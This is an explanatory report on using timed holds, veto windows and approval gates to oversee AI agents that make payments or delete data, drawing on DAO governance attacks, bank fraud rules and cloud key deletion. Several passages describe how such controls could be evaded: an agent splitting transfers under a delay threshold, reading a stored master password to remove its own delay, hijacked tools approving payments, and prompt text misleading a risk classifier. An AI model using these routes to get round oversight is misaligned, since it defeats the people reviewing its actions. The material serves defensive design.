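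Before robbing the Synthetify DAO in October 2023, the thief tested whether anyone was reviewing proposals by submitting more than 20 meaningless ones over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them. The thief then submitted a proposal that contained the theft, and it passed unopposed. Someone planning to defraud the payment company could test its reviewers in the same way with small, slightly odd invoices. If nobody questions a run of such invoices, the company should worry even if each payment was legitimate.

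Blockchains attract outside reviewers. In June 2026, researchers at L2BEAT, which assesses blockchain projects, noticed a suspicious proposal at Tornado Cash because it pointed to unpublished code. According to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*, a researcher from another group found that the proposal would replace an important address with one that had the same first 15 characters. Someone checking a payment screen that shows only part of an account number would miss this trick. In August, the exchange Binance said it had helped stop a suspicious proposal against a treasury of about $1.2 million. It had detected the proposal with less than 48 hours left, according to Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*.

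A delay also lets people protect themselves when they can't cancel an action. In November 2026, members of Unlock Protocol, a platform for selling memberships, passed a proposal that promised AI tools but listed three transfers of ownership to its author. The proposal could take effect on 1 December, and Coin Insider's *Unlock Warns Base Users to Revoke Approvals Over Proposal* reports that Unlock urged users to withdraw their payment permissions by 30 November. A company could similarly use a hold to warn staff to save their files before an agent deletes a shared folder.

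### Suspicious bank transfers

Several governments now let or require banks to slow some payments down. In the UK, a bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs the time to contact the customer or others and decide whether to pay. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids this, and cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

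The rule combines two methods discussed earlier by having the bank screen every payment but hold only the suspicious ones. The bank must also pay part of the cost of a mistaken hold, which discourages it from holding everything.

Fraud totals alone can't show how well the delay rule works. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the rule took effect, the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to scammers. A later change in losses could come from either measure, and reimbursement also gives banks a stronger reason to delay payments. A better test would be to count how many of the held payments were fraudulent, how many the bank stopped, and how many customers insisted on making anyway.

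Since July 2025, Singapore's Protection from Scams Act has let the police order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists on paying. An order lasts up to 30 days at first, and the police can extend it. Since October 2025, major banks there have also rejected transfers, or held them for 24 hours, if they would take more than half the money from an account with at least S$50,000. India's central bank announced in February 2026 that it would consult on "lagged credits", which would delay when recipients get the money from some digital payments.

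These rules deal with payers whom a scammer has already deceived, and waiting may not change their minds. The payment company is in a better position because the agent made the request and someone else reviews it. It loses that advantage if the reviewer relies on the thief's email instead of phoning the supplier.

### Encryption keys and sent email

Companies that store data with a cloud provider usually encrypt it. If they delete the encryption key, nobody, including the provider, can read the data again. The major providers therefore delay the deletion. Amazon's Key Management Service waits seven to 30 days, 30 by default, and anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion during that time. Google also waits 30 days by default. Microsoft keeps deleted keys recoverable for seven to 90 days, and customers can turn on a setting that prevents anyone from permanently deleting them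 sooner.

When a customer asks Amazon's cloud service to delete an encryption key, the key stops working immediately. Any program that still needs it fails while the deletion can still be cancelled, so the people who depend on it find out even if they missed the announcement. Amazon also lets customers set an alarm that goes off when something tries to use the key. Disabling something before deleting it is probably the most useful idea here for agents that delete things. An agent could disable an old supplier portal today and delete it in 30 days, and anyone who still used the portal would complain in the meantime.

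The wait has to be longer than the gap between uses. A key that protects a yearly archive could be disabled for 30 days without causing any failures. Disabling first also means that a mistaken request causes an outage immediately, and it doesn't help with payments or messages, which have no disabled state.

Gmail's "Undo send" gives the sender only 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds to cancel a message, with five as the default. Such a short delay can work because the sender is still looking at the screen and may notice a wrong name or a missing attachment. When an agent sends the message, there may be nobody at the screen to notice.

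### What carries over to AI agents

The parts that depend on software carry over well to AI agents. A proxy can copy the separation of roles, the expiry dates, the waiting period before the delay itself can be changed, and the limited power to stop actions quickly. Beanstalk's mistake with the order of events would be just as serious in a payment system.

A company's payments have fewer potential reviewers than a DAO's proposals. Strangers can inspect a DAO's proposals, and some do because they hold its tokens, work in security research or want the publicity. A company's payments are private, so only the people it assigns and alerts can object. Those employees also have less at stake than someone whose own savings are in a DAO's treasury. But that difference may matter less than it seems, because most of BONK's token holders didn't vote despite having money at stake.

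Privacy has one advantage, which is that a thief outside the company can't see who opens its announcements, whereas the Synthetify thief could see that nobody was voting. The company should also prevent the agent from reading the review records, since a thief who took control of the agent could read them too.

The payment agent also acts far more often than Compound's members do. It makes 40 payments a day, whereas they considered five proposals between late September and mid-October 2021. A two-day wait is reasonable for a change that affects billions of dollars in deposits, and it gives members around the world time to respond. The same wait on every invoice would leave 80 payments pending at any time. The delays DAOs use are therefore a better guide for rare, serious actions, such as giving the agent access to a new bank account.

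In Pahari and colleagues' study, 24 DAOs vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of them have no delay after the vote, and the other 15 wait between one and three days. Braintrust, a hiring network, waits at least seven days and sometimes 14 for major upgrades. The table below compares the main examples.

| Action | Length of delay | Who can cancel | Default on expiry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
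| Change to Compound | Two days, after five days of review and voting | The proposer, or anyone if the proposer loses the required votes | Anyone can execute it for 14 days | Missed the 2021 reward bug and slowed its repair, but allowed the cancellation of a flawed repair |
| Emergency change to Beanstalk, 2022 | 24 hours, before the decisive vote | Voters, by denying it a two-thirds majority | Nothing happens without that majority | Attacker borrowed the votes after the wait and stole about $77 million |
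| Suspicious UK bank transfer | Until the end of the fourth business day | The bank, after making enquiries | The bank must pay or refuse | Reimbursement rules began the same month, so fraud totals can't isolate the effect |
| Payments from a restricted account in Singapore | Up to 30 days at first | The police can lift the order | The customer can pay again unless the police extend the order | Reaches customers who ignore warnings; effect on losses uncertain |
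| Deletion of an Amazon encryption key | Seven to 30 days | Anyone with permission to manage the key | Permanent deletion | Failed attempts to use the key reveal who still needs it, but rare uses can be missed |
| Email sent from Gmail | Five to 30 seconds | The sender | The message goes out | Suits slips that the sender notices at once; wide use doesn't measure how many it stops |

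## Where such delays have been proposed for AI agents

Of 13 designs for AI agents from companies, developers and researchers, 11 include an approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it. Only three include a veto window. One of those three, an open-source cryptocurrency wallet called WAIaaS, is a working product for agents.

### Products that wait for approval

Cloudflare, which runs other companies' software on its own network, gives developers a function that saves a task and pauses it until someone approves it. The pause can last months, and the agent doesn't have to keep running during it. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an example program holds an expense claim for up to seven days. If nobody answers by then, the program raises an error and doesn't process the claim. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and refers the claim to a manager after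 24.

The developer has to write the timeout rule, however. The first example on Cloudflare's page processes the claim after the wait without checking that an approval arrived. A later example does check, which suggests that the waiting function returns an empty result when time runs out. If so, anyone who copied the first example would process claims that nobody had approved. A company should test the approval step by letting a harmless request expire before relying on it.

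AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts actions by risk. Agents can read data freely, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS recommends using fixed rules to sort the actions, because hostile text in a request could cause a language model to mark the request as low-risk.

AWS warns that sending everything to people produces rubber-stamp approvals, but under its own baseline, the supplier agent's 40 payments and 40 payment notices would all need approval every day. To reduce the number of approvals, AWS suggests letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as one notice template, and then allowing matching actions without further review. It advises making these permissions revocable, and either excluding higher-risk actions or asking the reviewer to reconfirm the permission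 periodically.

Two cryptocurrency wallets for agents also use approval gates. MetaMask holds a transaction for the user to approve by phone or email if a policy requires a second form of authentication or a threat scan flags the transaction. Cobo pauses operations above a set value until the owner reviews them.

### Approval gates in research

*Faramesh* (2026) describes a design for controlling what agents may execute. When a person approves an action, the software records the approval, then evaluates the action again under the current policy and facts before releasing it. The design combines an approval gate with a release check, but the check can catch a changed fact only if the policy covers that fact.

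Fokou, whose system takes snapshots before destructive actions, recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world. Zhang's program PunkGo, which charges agents for refused requests, also uses an approval gate.

*What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, an essay on Substack, proposes putting a layer of software between an agent and every service it uses. The agent could read files and emails immediately. Emails it writes and calendar entries would be queued as drafts until a reviewer approved the batch. Actions such as permanently deleting data would each need separate approval.

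The essay's example is a recruiting agent that, in one session, writes eight replies to candidates, schedules three interviews, updates five records and drafts a message to the hiring manager. All 17 actions go into the queue. The agent also tries to delete a candidate's file, and the software holds that action separately. Despite the essay's title, most of this is a batched approval gate, since the emails have not been sent and there is nothing to undo.

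The author estimates that a person could review such a batch in three to five minutes, or 11 to 18 seconds per action. A reviewer might spot a wrong name in that time but couldn't phone a supplier.

### Designs that release on a timer

*Time-Delayed Execution*, an entry in an online catalogue of interface designs, recommends showing a countdown of five seconds to several minutes before high-impact actions, during which the user can cancel with one click. The entry argues that users often find this more trustworthy than a confirmation pop-up because it doesn't interrupt their work, but it gives no measurements.

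It cites Gmail's "Undo send" as a model, and shares that button's weakness when an agent works with nobody at the screen.

WAIaaS has a longer delay. It runs on the owner's computer, between the agent and the blockchain, and sorts transactions by their value in dollars. Wallet Guy, in *4-Tier Security Model*, a post promoting the product, gives this example:

| Value | Tier | What the wallet does |
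|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | INSTANT | Sends the money at once |
| $100 to $500 | NOTIFY | Sends it at once and notifies the owner |
| $500 to $2,000 | DELAY | Waits 15 minutes, then sends it unless someone cancels |
| Over $2,000 | APPROVAL | Waits for the owner's approval |

The DELAY tier is a true veto window. Whether 15 minutes is long enough depends on how the owner hears about the transaction. Under the earlier model, an owner who takes five minutes on average to look has a 95% chance of seeing the transaction before the money leaves. For an owner who takes an hour on average, the chance is 22%. The post describes messages to the owner for the NOTIFY and APPROVAL tiers but not for DELAY, so anyone installing the wallet should confirm that delayed transactions also trigger a message.

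The limits in the example would also let an agent avoid the delay by splitting a payment. Ten transfers of $499 would all go out immediately and together stay just under the daily limit of $5,000. The owner would be notified of each transfer only after the money had gone.

A bigger weakness can arise during installation. Wallet Guy says that agents never see the master password, which controls the policies. But the project's code repository, also called WAIaaS, describes an option that lets an agent install the wallet by itself. This option saves the master password in a file on the same computer until someone changes the password and deletes the file. Until then, an agent that can read the file could presumably shorten or remove the delay. An owner can avoid this risk by installing the wallet without the agent's help.

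Slowlyy's *Transaction governance before final settlement* describes a wallet that delays every outgoing transfer and lets the owner veto it. The current version runs on a test network with a 30-minute delay, and the developers plan delays of three to 30 days for real money. They present features for AI agents only as a possibility.

A three-day delay is far too long for ordinary invoices. At the $5 an hour used in the earlier model, it would cost $360 per payment, while reviewing a $50,000 payment prevents at most $50 of expected loss. The delay makes more sense for savings that the owner rarely moves, because waiting costs almost nothing and a single theft could take the full balance.

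Slowlyy also proposes a signed receipt to inform the recipient that a payment is pending and could still be cancelled. A payment company could use this idea to give the real supplier a chance to object. When the agent requests the €18,000 payment, the proxy could send a notice with the last digits of the new account number to the supplier's old contact address. A supplier that hadn't changed banks would have a strong reason to reply. If the thief had broken into the supplier's email, the proxy would have to notify the supplier by phone or post.

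### Waiting for a condition

A hold can also wait for an event. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a central policy engine that adds six responses to the usual "allow" and "deny":

| Response | What happens | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until a condition holds or an optional timer runs out, then continues | Timed release, with no reviewer required |
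| Escalate | A person or another authority decides | Approval gate |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | None |
| Modify | The engine rewrites the action first | None |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition; if the deadline passes first, the engine decides again | A hold with a fresh decision on expiry |
| Rollback | The system returns to an earlier point and compensates for what the agent has done since | Undo and compensation |

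Pause and Defer differ in what happens when time runs out. If the proxy is waiting for the supplier to confirm its new account number, Pause with a four-hour timer lets the payment go ahead at 14:00 even if the supplier never answered. Under Defer, the engine evaluates the action again at 14:00 and will often pause it again or refer it to a person. Defer is the better choice for the €18,000 payment. Defer is neither a veto window nor, by itself, an approval gate, because software can confirm the condition it waits for without asking anyone.

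Tallam argues that the six responses cover every decision such a system needs, but calls this a structural argument, not a proof. None of the six is a veto window, though a developer could build one by adding an announcement and a cancel button to Pause. Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine, which reaches a decision in less than ten microseconds, but not the whole system with a live agent, so the tests don't show how often deferred actions would miss their deadlines.

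*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists "transaction cancellation windows" among the tools for recovering from an agent's mistakes, along with snapshots and message retraction. The paper doesn't specify how these windows should work, so the term could mean either a veto window or a form of undo.

Their main contribution is an audit of 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly described how the agent reaches its tools, and 37 clearly described how the system monitors or records its actions. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, while another 40 mentioned one but left out details such as its timing. Only two clearly described a way to recover after such an action.

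Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed technical documents, and one person did most of the classifying, so the counts are approximate. The counts also measure what developers publish, not what their systems do. Still, a buyer often can't tell from public documents whether a product asks for approval before or after it sends the money, and should ask the vendor to demonstrate it.

### Sending a small payment first

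*Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, another Substack essay, proposes making irreversible payments in stages. The agent first sends a tiny amount, then sends the rest only after the recipient confirms the test payment through a separate, trusted channel. A temporary hold can be one of the stages, but the main purpose of staging is to gather new evidence while little money is at risk.

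The essay describes an agent that pays creators in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent sends a payment to the recipient's correct address but on the wrong blockchain, where the recipient can't reach it. The amount is within limits, the address is on the approved list, and a simulation shows the transfer will succeed. All the automatic checks pass because none compares the blockchain with the one the recipient uses. A test payment would reveal the mistake at almost no cost.

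A test payment would help less against the thief in the supplier example. A €1 payment to the changed account would arrive, and the thief would confirm it by email. Only a call to the supplier's old number would expose the fraud, and the company could make that call without a test payment. The author acknowledges that a badly designed test can create false confidence, and that someone has to design a suitable test for each type of action.

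The method also suits repeated small purchases. If an agent pays a data service for each answer, it can check whether one answer was useful before buying the next. A limit on each payment wouldn't stop the agent from repeatedly buying useless answers, because each payment would be under the limit.

### How common timed release is

The table classifies the 13 designs by the controls they describe. It leaves out staged payment, which is a way of gathering evidence and can be combined with any of them.

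| Design | Controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Approval gate | Product |
| AWS | Approval gate | Guidance for customers |
| MetaMask | Approval gate | Product |
| Cobo | Approval gate | Product |
| WAIaaS | Veto window and approval gate | Product |
| Slowlyy | Veto window | Test version for people |
| *Time-Delayed Execution* | Veto window | Interface pattern |
| *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* | Approval gate and undo | Proposal |
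| *Faramesh* | Approval gate | Research |
| Tallam | Approval gate, undo and timed pause | Research |
| Fokou | Approval gate and undo | Research |
| Zhang's PunkGo | Approval gate | Research |
| Cordon | Approval gate | Research |

Approval gates clearly outnumber timed release among these 13 designs, but the sample is too small to show how rare timed release is in general. It also isn't random, and four of the designs are cryptocurrency wallets. Timed release also seems uncommon elsewhere. Microsoft's approval toolkit denies unanswered requests, and most of the agent programs whose behaviour Joshi could establish keep waiting for an answer.

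Vendors may prefer approval gates to veto windows because it is easier to defend a system that did nothing without permission than one that sent money because nobody objected. Many agents also work while their user is at the keyboard, so asking for approval is simple. Technical difficulty is a less likely reason, since a developer could turn Cloudflare's gate into a veto window by changing a few lines that run at the timeout, although the company would still need to announce pending actions reliably.

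### What laws and official guidance require

The main policy documents on AI agents call for human oversight and a way to stop the agent, but none legally requires holding an action for a set time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding rule among these proposals. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, but it doesn't set a waiting time. Its most specific check before an action is an approval gate for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

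As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until 2 December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date in force can be found in the current consolidated text. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article probably doesn't cover the supplier agent.

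The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. DIGIT reports that the NCSC distinguishes between systems where people approve actions beforehand, those where people monitor and can intervene, and those with no human review. A veto window has features of the first two, since people see the action in advance but don't have to approve it. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight together with technical controls, and named people responsible for the agent's actions.

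The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, including the NCSC, took a stricter position in May 2026, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Under that advice, an agent shouldn't make €18,000 payments, with or without a hold. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the supplier example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools. The attacker can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's own identity. A proxy's records would look normal too, so the reviewer has to check the payment itself, not just who requested it.

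Information Security Buzz reports that the guidance also puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. That principle supports accepting some delay but doesn't set its length.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) brings together the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, including interruptibility and human oversight. For oversight, it describes choosing tools according to the length and stakes of the task, such as reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting an agent partway through. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it can't require anyone to use a delay.

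Internet drafts have even less authority. They are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. They carry no official endorsement and expire after six months at most. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that users sign a list of permitted actions before an agent starts work. The list includes a "time window", which is the period in which the permission is valid, not a delay for review. This version of the draft expired on 22 November 2026.

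Signing permissions in advance doesn't replace a review of unusual actions. If the company had signed a permission to pay supplier invoices, it would have covered the payment to the thief's account unless it listed the allowed account numbers.

### Arguments for and against waiting

Supporters see delays as a backup for when other protections fail. Slowlyy's developers point out that a thief who gains control of an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can empty it almost immediately, whereas a delay gives the owner time to notice the break-in before the money is gone. The essay on undo layers makes a related argument about software that monitors agents. If an action is still on hold when the monitor raises an alarm, the damage can be prevented rather than only reported. A delay also allows time for checks that are too slow to run before every action.

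A backstop is especially useful when an agent repeats a mistake. The essay on staged payments argues against treating agents' errors like ordinary fraud. Companies can budget for fraud because the losses are mostly independent, but an agent can apply one wrong assumption to a thousand payments. If someone discovers the mistake, the company can freeze every payment still on hold, about 11 in the earlier example. The earlier formula for the length of the hold leaves out this benefit because it treats each payment separately.

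Critics worry that such controls give a false sense of security. An opinion article in Gulf News argues against relying on an emergency stop button, because stopping an agent may not stop a payment if the agent has already passed the instruction to another system. The article cites the NCSC's advice that emergency controls may need to cut agents' network access and their links to their models, as well as end their processes. A hold gives the same false sense of security if the agent can bypass it and reach the bank directly.

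Requiring a person's approval can also give false assurance. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind research on possible attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. These criticisms concern stop buttons and approvals, but they apply at least as strongly to a veto window, because a tired reviewer can let a payment through by doing nothing.

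OpenAI has a rule that calls for a pause if nobody responds, whereas a cancellable delay lets the action go ahead. According to Gulf News, staff who receive one of the company's most severe monitoring alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise the activity should be paused. If the agent can continue during those 30 minutes, however, the rule is too slow to stop a single irreversible action. The supplier agent would make two or three more payments in that time. A payment company could combine the two methods by freezing all held payments as soon as an alert arrives and releasing them only when someone has cleared the alert.

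The third position is that software should check actions immediately instead of making people wait. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a standard for agents' wallets on the Ethereum blockchain. The wallet executes a transaction only with cryptographic proof that the transaction complies with the owner's policy. This kind of check works at any hour and isn't affected by fatigue. The coding study also supports automation, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

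But a proof of compliance doesn't rule out errors that the policy fails to cover. The USDC payment on the wrong blockchain complied with every written rule, and the payment to the thief's account might too. Software can detect that an account number is new, but it can't tell from the company's own records whether the supplier really changed banks. That information has to come from outside the company, and getting it takes time.

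Whether to check or wait therefore depends on where the missing information is. If it is already in a database, software should check it at once, since a delay only gives the facts time to change. If it has to come from a supplier, a colleague or a slower monitor, the hold should last long enough for the answer to arrive. Tallam's Defer suits this kind of wait.
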